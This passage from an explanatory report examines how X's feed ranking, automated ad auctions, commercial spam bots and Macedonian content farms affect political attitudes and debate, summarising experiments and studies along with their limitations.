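| Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change of about two degrees to three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the effect is less certain than that comparison suggests. The final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted a month. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions.

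This experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about the other party. It does not show that X's ranking does so, since X does not sort posts by these eight features. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts overall drew more than non-political ones. If that is typical, a system that maximises engagement would spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general. Rathje and colleagues found that naming opponents greatly increased sharing, but they studied posts by news outlets and members of Congress, and the effect may differ for the mix of posts in an ordinary feed.

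The re-ranking had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since tried other re-rankings with browser extensions.)

### Switching X's ranking on, and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X actually used. The polling company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States, and the researchers paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

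Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. This allowed Gauthier and colleagues to run two experiments at once. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched ranking on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed switched it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between each group that switched and the people who kept their original feed.

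| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Gives priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
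| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% thought the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched ranking on. The estimated differences are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question and 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events showed a statistically clearer but still modest shift of 0.12 standard deviations.

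Too few participants cannot explain why switching ranking off had no effect, because that half of the experiment was three times as large.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. The estimated effect of switching ranking on was almost exactly zero. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), published by Hodler's university, St. Gallen, suggests that opinions about current issues change more easily than party identity, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift. The result is also compatible with the two-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found, since they removed nearly all of the hostile posts, a far more drastic change than choosing a different feed.

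The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference. If it is real, the feed mostly strengthened opinions among people already open to them and persuaded few others.

### Why the two switches had different effects

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference through the accounts that people follow. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained:

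- 58% fewer posts from news organisations
- 27% more from political activists, both liberal and conservative
- about 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal ones

People who switch ranking on therefore see posts from activists they have never followed. Some then follow those activists, whose posts also start to appear in their chronological feeds. The researchers checked this in the chronological feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks with ranking on. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher in these feeds than in those of people who had never switched ranking on.

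People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably followed the activists they found most engaging long before the study began. Switching ranking off did not make them unfollow anyone, so those activists remained in their feeds.

The same reasoning applies to Meta's experiment, which only tested switching ranking off. If years of ranking had already influenced whom people followed on Facebook, a chronological feed would have kept showing them much of the same material. The finding that attitudes did not change would then be weak evidence about the earlier effects of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues point out that political polarisation did fall in a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether, and so also stopped seeing the accounts they followed there.

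This is a good explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. They showed that switching ranking on changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that the change in whom they followed caused the change in opinion. People may also keep an opinion once they have formed it, whatever their feed contains afterwards. And those who had chosen a chronological feed were already slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but it cannot rule out differences in personality.

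Nobody has yet published a reverse version of Meta's experiment, in which people who have never used Facebook's ranking switch it on, and such people would be hard to find. So the new reading of the 2020 result, though plausible, rests on evidence from a different platform.

### Is X's tilt to the right a side effect?

As defined earlier, an effect is a political side effect only if the system's goal includes no political outcome. This seems likely for Twitter in 2020. Huszár and colleagues found the tilt to the right two years before Elon Musk bought the company, and nothing in their results suggests that anyone had planned it. Twitter staff helped publish the finding.

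The case for a side effect is weaker for X in 2023, though there is a good argument for it. Posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect if the system ranked for engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, described the change in attitudes as a possible "by-product of the attention economy". He expected that ranking for engagement could favour other political sides in countries where the supply of posts was different.

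The tilt toward conservative content could partly reflect differences in what each side posts. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (2025) reports that the two sides' sharing habits differed in data from 2007 to 2019, more than 70% of which predates Twitter's ranked feed. Conservative activists might also write posts that get more reactions. Even with the tilt, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in participants' ranked feeds in the summer of 2023, by 33% to 17%, in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Without ranking, the shares were 32% and 15%, so ranking narrowed the gap only slightly.

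Part of that narrowing could come simply from adding posts by strangers to the feed. A Democrat who follows hardly any conservatives will see more of them in almost any feed that does this, and the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and independents, adding strangers' posts should have lowered the conservative share unless those posts were mostly conservative, but it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

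X's paid subscription offers a commercial explanation that has little to do with engagement. Subscribers get a blue checkmark, and Bekavac and Mayer found that the code X released in 2023 multiplied a paying author's scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. If conservatives were more likely to subscribe, selling visibility would have tilted the feed to the right without any political aim. By 2025 these multipliers were gone, but the ranking model still received information about who had a checkmark.

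The other possibility is that Musk, the platform's owner, wanted the tilt. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, a year after the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues and a few months before the test by Morosini and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the owner's preferences. If the tilt grew after Musk bought the platform, that would suggest his influence, but the studies from 2020, 2023 and 2024 cannot show whether it did because they measured different things on different kinds of accounts.

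In the code X released in 2025, its language model Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking". Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that used it, but they could not check what the unreleased parts do with it. The ranking could also develop a political preference without the label, because a model can learn to favour certain authors even if no line of code mentions politics.

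X could settle much of this from its own records by comparing the scores its system gave to pairs of posts, one from the left and one from the right, that similar users saw equally often and reacted to in the same way. If the scores were equal on average, engagement would be enough to explain the tilt. If the posts from the right had scored higher, something else would have to explain the difference, whether paid checkmarks, a badly calibrated model or a deliberate choice.

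## Do automated advertising systems favour some political messages and fund some publishers?

Ranked feeds also contain advertisements, which the platform sells separately. While a page loads, software auctions the ad space to advertisers who want to reach the person opening the page. Political parties compete in these auctions with shops, banks and each other. When the ad appears on another website, that site's publisher receives a share of the winner's payment. The publisher may be a newspaper or a site full of invented stories.

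### How an advertisement wins its place

The highest bid does not always win. Facebook told advertisers in 2019 that it subsidised "relevant" advertisements, which could therefore beat higher bids. It judged relevance by how likely the person was to respond and by the quality of the advertisement, which it measured partly from how people reacted to it, for example by hiding it. In simplified form:

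value in the auction = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign for a rent cap and a campaign for better bus timetables each bid €5 per click and have the same quality score. The software predicts that 2% of people will click on the rent advertisement and 1% on the bus advertisement. Showing the rent advertisement once is worth €5 × 0.02 = €0.10, and showing the bus advertisement once is worth €0.05. The bus campaign would have to bid €10 per click to match that €0.10.

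The prediction also varies from person to person. If tenants click on the rent advertisement 2% of the time and landlords 0.5%, the same €5 bid is worth €0.10 for a tenant and €0.025 for a landlord. Ad delivery optimisation will therefore show a campaign aimed at both groups mostly to tenants.

Many advertisers set a budget and an objective, such as reaching as many people as possible, and leave the bidding to the platform. *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Meta has automated more of the process. Its Andromeda system narrows tens of millions of advertisements and variations to a few thousand likely matches before ranking them, and its Advantage+ tools can choose the audience, budget and placement.

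### Why opponents cost more to reach

To find out how this affects politics, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, spent about $13,700 on Facebook advertisements. These were mainly copies of real advertisements for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders and a neutral one that encouraged people to vote. The advertisements in each comparison ran at the same time, from the same account, with the same budget and target audience.

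Facebook tells advertisers where their viewers live but not which party they support. The researchers therefore uploaded lists of registered voters in North Carolina, with only Democrats from one set of regions and only Republicans from the other, so that a viewer's location revealed their party. They also ran the test with the regions swapped. Democrats made up about 69% of the audience for the Sanders advertisement, 47% for the neutral one and 39% for Trump's.

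Prices also differed. On the first day of a campaign aimed at people whom Facebook had classed as conservative, the Trump advertisement reached 7,588 users at $10.98 per thousand showings, while the Sanders advertisement reached 4,772 at $15.39. The Trump advertisement was at a disadvantage with a liberal audience, and the neutral advertisement cost about the same for both audiences.

The penalty grew as the campaign went on, because the software started with the people who were cheapest to reach. The first thousand liberals cost the Sanders campaign about $5 and the first thousand conservatives about $10. After it had reached 10,000 people in each group, another thousand liberals cost about $15 and another thousand conservatives about $37.

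In one experiment, Facebook's software evidently predicted users' interest in an advertisement partly from the page it linked to, not only from users' reactions. Ali and colleagues ran three identical-looking copies of an advertisement that showed an American flag and invited people to register to vote. Every user who clicked arrived at the same government page. When Facebook's software checked the link, however, the researchers' server gave it the text of Trump's website, Sanders's website or a neutral page, depending on the copy. Reaching conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the "Sanders" copy as with the "Trump" copy.

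These results come from one small set of advertisements. The skew also disappeared when the researchers targeted donors to the two campaigns, perhaps because Facebook had too little data on these donors. The small budgets are a less serious limitation, since 82% of political advertisements on Facebook at the time cost less than $100.

The system in this experiment made it cheaper for parties to reach their own supporters than their opponents' supporters, but did not favour the left or the right. This encourages campaigns to mobilise supporters rather than persuade opponents. Mobilising is not necessarily worse for affective polarisation than persuading. Ali and colleagues cite research in which people became more partisan after seeing messages from politicians they opposed.

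In January 2022 Facebook removed targeting options that referred to sensitive topics, including political affiliation. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that advertisers got around this before the 2022 US midterm elections by spending millions of dollars on ads targeted by substitute categories, such as hobbies or tastes that differ sharply by party or race. Removing targeting options also doesn't change how the platform decides which people in the target audience see an ad. An advertiser who accepts a broader audience leaves more of that decision to the platform.

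### Do some parties get more for their money?

Real campaigns differ from one another in far more ways than the researchers' copies did. Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, analysed 81,549 advertisements from the 2021 German federal election that cost €9.8 million in total. On average, an advertisement was shown 127 times per euro. The Greens got 36 showings per euro, the pro-business FDP 182, and the far-right AfD 203.

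Several things could explain this gap. Green voters have above-average incomes, so commercial advertisers may bid more for them. The AfD campaigns on subjects such as immigration, which attract attention on social media, and advertisements that attract attention get a discount in the auction. The parties also chose different audiences. Bär and colleagues could observe only the advertisements that each party ran, so they could not tell whether the software favoured the AfD or the AfD's advertisements were more engaging.

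They tried to narrow this down by training a model to predict each advertisement's reach from its targeting, timing, tone and other features. The AfD's advertisements exceeded their predicted reach by only 2.2% of the average reach, and the FDP's by 10.1%. But the model's inputs included the party, so its predictions may already include part of any favouritism. The model also explained only 40% of the variation in reach, and much of the rest may depend on prices and predictions that Meta does not publish.

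A better test is to have different parties run the same advertisement. *The Cost of Reach* describes such an experiment with three Dutch parties, which placed 135 identical advertisements from their official accounts during the 2022 municipal elections. One party paid 9–11% less per thousand users than the others. Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, with 30 parties in eight countries before the 2024 European elections, using advertisements that only encouraged people to vote. Prices differed between parties in the same country by 4% on average and by 27% at most. The gaps were largest when the parties did not target a particular audience.

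So a party's name or account seems to make a fairly small difference to the price, much smaller than the price gap between the Greens and the AfD. These experiments cannot show whether the auction charges less for divisive messages, because none of the advertisements contained one. If anger makes an advertisement cheaper, a party that uses anger pays less even if the software treats every party alike.

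Delivery can also favour particular audiences. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) examined about 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European elections, focusing on those whose sponsors had not targeted men or women. They compared advertisements with similar content, timing and age targeting, and found that for populist parties the gap between the male and female shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider in men's favour. An audience that would otherwise be 52% male and 48% female would become about 55% male and 45% female.

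The gap was 7.0 points wider in men's favour for advertisements from far-right parties than for those from centrist parties, and 7.4 points narrower for those from far-left parties. Bär, Corso and colleagues suspect that the software had learned which users responded to similar messages in the past. Their data are again observational, and a statistical description of an advertisement's text and pictures cannot capture everything that makes it appeal more to men.

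A similar pattern appeared in New Zealand in 2026. According to Jensen, the public broadcaster RNZ found that 92 of the more than 500 advertisements the centre-right National Party had run that year had reached only men. Thirteen of the Greens' advertisements had reached only women, and none had reached only men. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this split the parties requested and how much the software added. In the European Union, researchers can no longer repeat these tests on current campaigns, because Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising there when new transparency rules took effect in October 2025.

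### How a shop can change who sees a message

Other advertisers' bids can skew who sees an advertisement, even if users' reactions do not. The best evidence comes from a non-political advertisement for careers in science and engineering. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and asked the platform to show it to both men and women aged 18 and over.

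The advertisement was shown about 2.5 million times to men and about 2.0 million times to women. The gap was largest among people aged 35 to 44, with 45% more showings to men. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it (0.167% of showings, against 0.131% for men), so they should have seen it more often if predicted clicks had been the only influence. The skew also did not depend on women's education or employment in each country, so the software had probably not just copied local attitudes.

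Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that other advertisers were keener to reach women than men. Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average, and the premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. Shopping behaviour may explain the higher bids, since women who clicked on one online shop's advertisements were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their basket.

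Suppose the careers website bids up to 20 cents for anyone, while a shop bids 15 cents for a man and 25 cents for a woman. If everything else is equal, the careers advertisement is shown to the man but not to the woman. The shop has no interest in who becomes an engineer, but its bid affects who hears about the job. This is an externality of the kind described earlier.

The website paid almost the same for clicks from men and from women, about 12 cents, and its bills did not include the auctions it had lost, so it could not have detected the problem from them. Men also received more showings in smaller tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, although on Instagram they were more likely than women to click. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the competing bids, and they call their evidence on competition "suggestive rather than conclusive".

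Political advertisers compete with the same shops, so the mechanism should affect them too. In the Dutch experiment, women and people aged 18 to 24 cost more to reach. In the 2024 European experiment, younger users again tended to cost more to reach, but Votta and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women. Commercial demand probably raises the price of reaching some voters, but the voters affected vary by country and over time.

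### Which publishers the money reaches

When a company buys advertising through an automated exchange, it often pays to reach a type of person rather than to appear on a particular website. The exchange can place the advertisement on any participating site that such a person visits, so a household brand can easily fund a publisher it has never heard of.

Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, measured how often advertising funds misinformation websites. They combined ratings of 5,485 websites, 1,276 of which published misinformation, with records of which companies had advertised on them between 2019 and 2021. Advertising supported about three quarters of the misinformation sites. Among American sites rated by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news outlets, 2.7% of misinformation sites had a paywall, compared with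 25% of the others.

The share of the companies whose ads had appeared on at least one misinformation site ranged from 46% to 82% across industries. Ahmad and colleagues also had weekly data for the 100 most active advertisers of each year. In an average week, 79.8% of those that used automated advertising platforms had ads on misinformation sites, compared with 7.7% of those that did not.

This tenfold difference does not prove that automation caused all of the placements, because companies that use the platforms may also advertise more, and on more sites. But the difference remained substantial after the researchers accounted for industry and changes over time, and automated placement across huge numbers of websites is a plausible reason for it. Not all of the misinformation was political, but the Vietnamese network described earlier, which published fabricated political news, earned money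 from unwitting advertisers in the same way in 2026.

Most managers do not know that this is happening. Ahmad and colleagues surveyed 442 executives and managers, and only 20% believed that their company's advertisements had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Many asked the researchers to check. Of their companies that were in the data, about 81% had appeared on such sites. The managers also underestimated the role of automation, guessing that about 45% of companies using advertising platforms ended up on misinformation sites, when the researchers had measured 79.8%.

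Some customers object when they learn that a company's advertisements appear on misinformation sites. In another experiment, 4,039 Americans chose a $25 gift card from one of six companies. Some were then told that their chosen company's advertisements had recently appeared on such sites, and participants could then change their choice. About 4% of those who weren't told switched, and telling people raised this by 13 percentage points. By their own ratings, the new card was worth about 39% less to those who switched.

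Customers still punished the company when told that automated platforms had played a large part in placing the advertisements. The effect fell only slightly, to 10 points. Customers had less power over the platforms, but the experiment let them sign a petition asking platforms to block such placements. Telling them about the platforms' role raised the share who clicked on the petition from 14% to about 19%.

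## What have spam and marketing bots done to public debates?

Owners of spam bots get attention without paying platforms for advertising by having automated accounts join conversations that are already popular. Sending the messages costs almost nothing. In 1994, an American law firm advertised its immigration services in more than 6,000 online discussion groups at once, regardless of their topics. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) describes this as the first mass campaign of its kind and names low cost as one of the main reasons spam became so common.

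### What the bots do to be seen

An earlier work, Ferrara (2017), in *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion*, examined ready-made tools for building Twitter bots. The tools could:

- find posts that contain a chosen phrase or hashtag and repost them
- reply automatically to posts that match a rule
- search for news articles on a subject and post links to them
- follow everyone who uses a hashtag, or everyone who follows a particular account

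Some bot tools required no programming, and some companies rented out bots for a monthly fee. Even if their owner is only selling phone cases, such bots can change the debate on a political hashtag.

Bots that advertise under a popular hashtag push other posts out of sight. Suppose people post 20 messages an hour about a rent strike, and bots add 80 advertisements under the same hashtag. Someone who reads the newest 50 posts will find about 10 from people. Posts from both tenants and landlords become harder to find, even though the bots have not taken a side.

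Reposting by bots makes a message look more popular than it is. CJR's advice to journalists, *Bots manipulate trends*, warns that readers take a high repost count as a genuine sign of support. DFRLab's *#BotSpot* (2017) points out that bots can also make a phrase or hashtag trend. People who follow none of the bots may then see it.

Many bots recycle text from a shared library of messages, put together by the owner of their botnet (a large group of linked bots). David Broniatowski, an engineer at George Washington University, explained in Healio's *Twitter bots, Russian trolls pollute vaccine ‘debate’ online* (2018) that this makes it look as though many people agree. If the owner fills the library with posts that have already spread well, it will probably contain a lot of outrage, for the reasons given earlier.

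Following people in bulk builds an audience, because some of them follow back. It may also make them more trusting. Ferrara's history of spam describes a 2006 experiment at Indiana University in which 16% of recipients gave their login details in response to a fake email from a stranger, compared with 72% when the email appeared to come from a friend. A Twitter follower is a much weaker connection than a friend, so the effect is probably smaller there.

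### A debate about e-cigarettes

Ferrara (2017) also measured spam in the public debate about tobacco and e-cigarettes. He collected more than 9 million tweets on the subject from January to September 2015, including tweets about health campaigns. About a third, 3.06 million, contained words that he associated with spam, such as "giveaway", "deals" and "bluray". Some of these tweets advertised vaping products or films. Some combined tobacco words with television series or news events, including the shooting at a Black church in Charleston that June.

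The estimate of a third is probably too high. Two people picked out 87 spam words, and every tweet containing one counted as spam. The list included "win" and "movie", which ordinary people also use. It also included the name of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 when New York police tried to arrest him on suspicion of selling untaxed cigarettes. Many tweets that mentioned both Garner and cigarettes were presumably political comments by real people.

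Most of the spam does not seem to have spread far. About 74,000 accounts had posted more than one of these tweets. More than 27,000 of them were crude spammers that posted constantly but received few reposts. Another 46,000 or so gained followers quickly, partly by following each other, but they too were reposted far less often than they tweeted. Only 438 accounts both gained followers quickly and received many reposts per tweet. Ferrara checked these by hand and found that they were accounts such as those of films, television shows and tobacco sellers, not bots.

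In the discussion of the 2016 US presidential election, people reposted bots about as often as they reposted other people. But Ferrara notes that it is usually impossible to find out who runs political bots, so this result may be weak evidence about commercial ones.

### Vaccine tweets from 2014 to 2017

The best-known evidence that commercial bots can favour one side concerns vaccination, a political issue in the United States because many states let parents refuse vaccines on grounds of belief. In *Weaponized Health Communication*, Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues (2018) collected 1,793,690 tweets about vaccines from July 2014 to September 2017. They took known bots and trolls (here meaning people who hide their identity to provoke conflict) from seven public lists and compared their tweets with a random sample from the same period. They also used detection software to sort other accounts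 into likely humans, likely bots and uncertain cases.

| Type of account | What it posted about vaccines |
|---|---|
| Content polluters, which spread malware and unsolicited advertising | Antivaccine messages 75% more often than average nonbot users |
| Traditional spambots, which are easy to recognise as automated | Less antivaccine content than nonbot users |
| Sophisticated bots | More vaccine tweets than average users, for both sides |
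| Russian trolls | More vaccine tweets than average users, for both sides |
| Accounts that the software could not classify | More polarised and more antivaccine content than nonbot users |

The 75% figure means that for every 100 antivaccine messages from a group of average users, an equal number of content polluters posted 175. Content polluters may still have written only a small share of all antivaccine tweets. Nobody knows what share came from commercial bots, because the software could not classify the accounts behind 93% of a random sample of vaccine tweets.

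The Internet Research Agency, a company backed by the Russian government, ran the Russian accounts as part of an influence operation. Of their tweets under the hashtag #VaccinateUS, 43% supported vaccination, 38% opposed it and 19% were neutral. In KQED's *America’s vaccine wars stoked by Russian bots and troll armies*, Broniatowski pointed out that even an equal split exaggerates opposition, because most Americans support vaccines. Suppose that 90 of 100 posts by people support vaccination and 10 oppose it. If bots or trolls add 50 posts for each side, the share of posts opposing vaccination rises from 10% to 30% (60 of 200). Commercial bots that repost both sides of an argument would have the same effect.

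### Were the antivaccine posts clickbait?

Sandra Crouse Quinn, one of the researchers, said in GW Today's *Russian Trolls, Bots Influence Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018) that content polluters "seem to use anti-vaccine messages as bait" to get clicks on advertisements and malicious links. If she is right, the antivaccine messages were a political side effect. But she inferred this from what the accounts posted, and Broniatowski and colleagues wrote that they could not tell how much of the messaging was a tactic and how much reflected real opposition to vaccines.

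Traditional spambots posted less antivaccine content than people did, although their owners presumably wanted clicks too. The bots may have been too crude to adapt their messages to an audience.

It is also uncertain whether antivaccine posts made good bait on Twitter. *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* (Wawrzuta, Jaworski and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies comparing the popularity of antivaccine and provaccine content. Antivaccine content was more popular in eight, provaccine content was more popular in two, and the other two found no difference. Most of the eight concerned YouTube or Instagram. Of the two Twitter studies, one found that antivaccine messages got more reposts and the other found that they got fewer.

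Broniatowski and colleagues suggest another explanation: opponents of vaccination used botnets that others had built for marketing. That would make the messages an influence operation for hire, not a side effect. Some botnet owners may also have opposed vaccination.

A simpler possibility is that nobody chose the subject. Bots often repost or modify what people write, and a bot that reposts whatever is popular will spread antivaccine messages whenever they are popular. That would also be a side effect, and even less deliberate than using the messages as bait.

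Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by looking at what else the accounts posted. Accounts that used vaccines as bait should also have used other heated subjects, such as guns or immigration, and linked to advertisements or malware. A hired network would more likely have concentrated on vaccines for a limited time, with links to campaign material or no links. Content polluters mentioned vaccine-preventable diseases less often than average users did, but this is consistent with all of the explanations.

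### The study in which most bots supported vaccines

In *Communities, Bots and Vaccinations*, Yuan, Schuchard and Crooks (2019) studied tweets about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine from February and March 2015, after a measles outbreak at Disneyland in California. Bots made up 1.45% of the users and wrote 4.59% of the tweets, so the average bot posted about three times as much as the average user. Of the bots, 77% were provaccine.

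Most of the bots were provaccine because most users who took a side were, which does not mean that the bots pushed the debate towards vaccination. Bots made up 1.51% of provaccine users and 1.16% of antivaccine users, according to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Examining Emergent Communities and Social Bots Within the Polarized Online Vaccination Debate*. Like people, the bots mainly reposted accounts that shared their position, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may have deepened the separation between the two groups.

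Both studies could be right. Yuan and colleagues counted all bots together, including any that posted news or health advice, while Broniatowski and colleagues separated them by type. A small group of advertising bots could lean against vaccines even if bots as a whole did not. One study also covered five weeks and the other more than three years, and they used different methods to identify bots.

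### Why the counts disagree

The number of bots a study finds can depend heavily on its detection method. One of the most common tools is Botometer, developed by researchers at Indiana University and the University of Southern California. Pew Research Center explains that Botometer examines over a thousand features of an account and gives the account a score from 0 to 1. It was trained on more than 30,000 accounts that people had already labelled as bots or humans. Strong signs of a bot include constant posting, a default profile and a random-looking username.

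Researchers then have to decide how high an account's score must be to count it as a bot. Ferrara used 0.5, while Pew Research Center used 0.43 because that worked best on accounts people had checked by hand (*The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5*). A lower threshold catches more bots but also wrongly flags more people.

| Study | Debate on Twitter | Tool | Accounts classed as bots |
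|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Measles vaccine, 2015 | DeBot | 1.45% |
| Ferrara | US presidential election, 2016 | Botometer | About 15% |
| *Bots’ Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* | Covid-19 vaccines, in Spanish, 2020–21 | Botometer | 14.31% of provaccine and 16.19% of antivaccine users |

Some of this tenfold difference may be real, since the debates took place in different years and languages. But DeBot detects accounts that act in close synchrony, so it misses bots that work alone, while Botometer can misclassify an unusually active person as a bot.

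When bots are rare, even a small error rate can make a detection tool greatly overcount them. Ferrara puts Botometer's accuracy above 95%. If a tool correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people, and 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, it will flag 475 bots and 475 people. The estimated share of bots will be 9.5% instead of 5%, and half of the flagged accounts will belong to people. If only 1% of the accounts were bots, the estimate would be 5.9%.

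Another weakness of Ferrara's election estimate is that he tested only the 50,000 most active of the nearly 2.8 million accounts in the discussion and assumed that bots were about as common among the rest. Bots typically post constantly, so they were probably less common among the accounts he did not test.

Some accounts can't be correctly labeled as either human or bot, because a person may write some of the posts and leave the rest to software. DFRLab compares bot software to an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot can turn on and off. Language models make bots harder to identify because a bot no longer has to repeat the same few sentences.

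Researchers have also lost much of their access to the data. Wawrzuta and colleagues note that Facebook and Instagram stopped automatic downloads of public posts in 2018, which is one reason so many studies used Twitter. X ended free access to its data in 2023. A 2017 estimate that 9–15% of Twitter accounts were bots still circulates, and Gaweł, Mańdziuk and colleagues (2021) repeated it in *Effects of Pope Francis' Religious Authority and Media Coverage*. That estimate was made before the platform changed its owner and rules and before chatbots became common, so it is not reliable for X in 2026.

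### How many people saw the bots' posts

The number of bots also matters less than how many people see their posts. *Limited role of bots in spreading vaccine critical information* (2020) used 21 million vaccine tweets from 2017 to 2019 to examine whom 53,188 active American Twitter users followed and reposted. The median user could have seen 757 tweets about vaccines, including 27 that criticized them and none from bots. A quarter of users could have seen 12 or more vaccine tweets from bots. 2.1% of users had reposted vaccine content from a bot, while 4.5% had reposted something critical of vaccines.

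People who already saw a lot of antivaccine content had more contact with bots. For 5.8% of users, most of the vaccine tweets they could have seen were critical, and 8.8% of this group had reposted a bot. Bots may have encouraged these users, or the users may have chosen to follow accounts that agreed with them, some of which happened to be bots.

These figures suggest that commercial bots had little direct influence on what most Americans read about vaccines, even if they posted more antivaccine messages than average. However, the estimate of what people could have seen is based on the accounts they followed, so it leaves out tweets they found through a search, a hashtag page or a list of trending topics, where spam bots try hardest to be seen. People may also change how they behave because they suspect that bots are present, as Tsvetkova and colleagues point out. For example, someone who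 has never seen a bot might dismiss a real opponent as one.

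## Who runs political content farms, and how does money choose the message?

Researchers could not ask the owners of the vaccine bots what they wanted, but the owners of content farms are easier to find because someone has to register the websites, hire the presenters and collect the advertising money. A few have explained how they started publishing political content, and several had tried other subjects first.

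### Veles, 2016

In 2016 young people in Veles, a poor town of 45,000 in what is now North Macedonia, ran more than a hundred websites that published viral and often false stories supporting Donald Trump. In *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, Hughes and Waismel-Manor tried to find out why. Hughes went to Veles in 2018 and interviewed nine people, three of whom made such stories. The researchers also interviewed Mirko Ceselkoski, who had taught many of the site owners internet marketing, and they paid $797 to take his course.

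The three story-makers reported earning around €1,000 a month in extra income, in a town where the average net wage was $380. An average web page brought in about $1,200, according to the University of Haifa's *The Recipe for Fake News* (2020). Locals said six people had made more than $1 million in 2016, though that is hearsay. The money came from Google AdSense and similar advertising services.

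Ceselkoski said that some of his students began with pages about health and celebrities, then found that politics got more engagement and earned more. They tried advertisements against both Trump and Hillary Clinton, and the ones against Clinton spread further and made more money. His course teaches students to choose a subject with a large following, narrow it down, check ten competing pages every day and copy what works. They spend up to $10 a day testing different versions of an advertisement. Hughes and Waismel-Manor could not distinguish the course from others on making money online, apart from its few references to the 2016 election.

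He also had a rule for how much to invent, which was "80% truth, 20% not truth". A page needed some false stories to offer anything that ordinary news sites lacked, but readers would soon stop trusting it if every story was false.

OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), an investigation by a network of journalists, gives a different account of how the business began. It traces the town's first site about American politics to September 2015 and to Trajche Arsov, a lawyer who calls himself a libertarian. He and his brother had briefly run a site about cars. They also tried liberal content, but Arsov said they could find only 10 liberal Facebook groups for every 100 conservative ones, and that their profiles lasted longer in the conservative groups. The brothers would therefore have had far fewer places to reach liberals, even if liberals had been just as eager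 to click.

Arsov's motives were mixed. He admired two Republican senators and worked with two American conservative publishers, one of whom wrote more than 40 articles for his site. A member of Russia's Internet Research Agency visited Macedonia three months before the site appeared, but the journalists found no connection between her and Veles. His neighbours seem to have copied him because word spread that political content made money.

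Nine interviews is a small sample, and Ceselkoski has a reason to exaggerate, since he advertises himself as the man who helped Trump win. But he and Arsov describe the same sequence, starting with other subjects, moving to both political sides, and then settling on the side that earned more. Hughes and Waismel-Manor also cite Jestin Coler, an American registered as a Democrat who made a fortune from fake stories about Clinton. He said he had also tried writing for liberals, but they never fell for the stories.

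### What generative AI changed

Many of the site owners in Veles barely spoke English, so they copied articles that Americans had written. A language model can write a fluent script in any major language, and other programs now generate the voice, presenter, pictures and thumbnail (the small image people see before they click).

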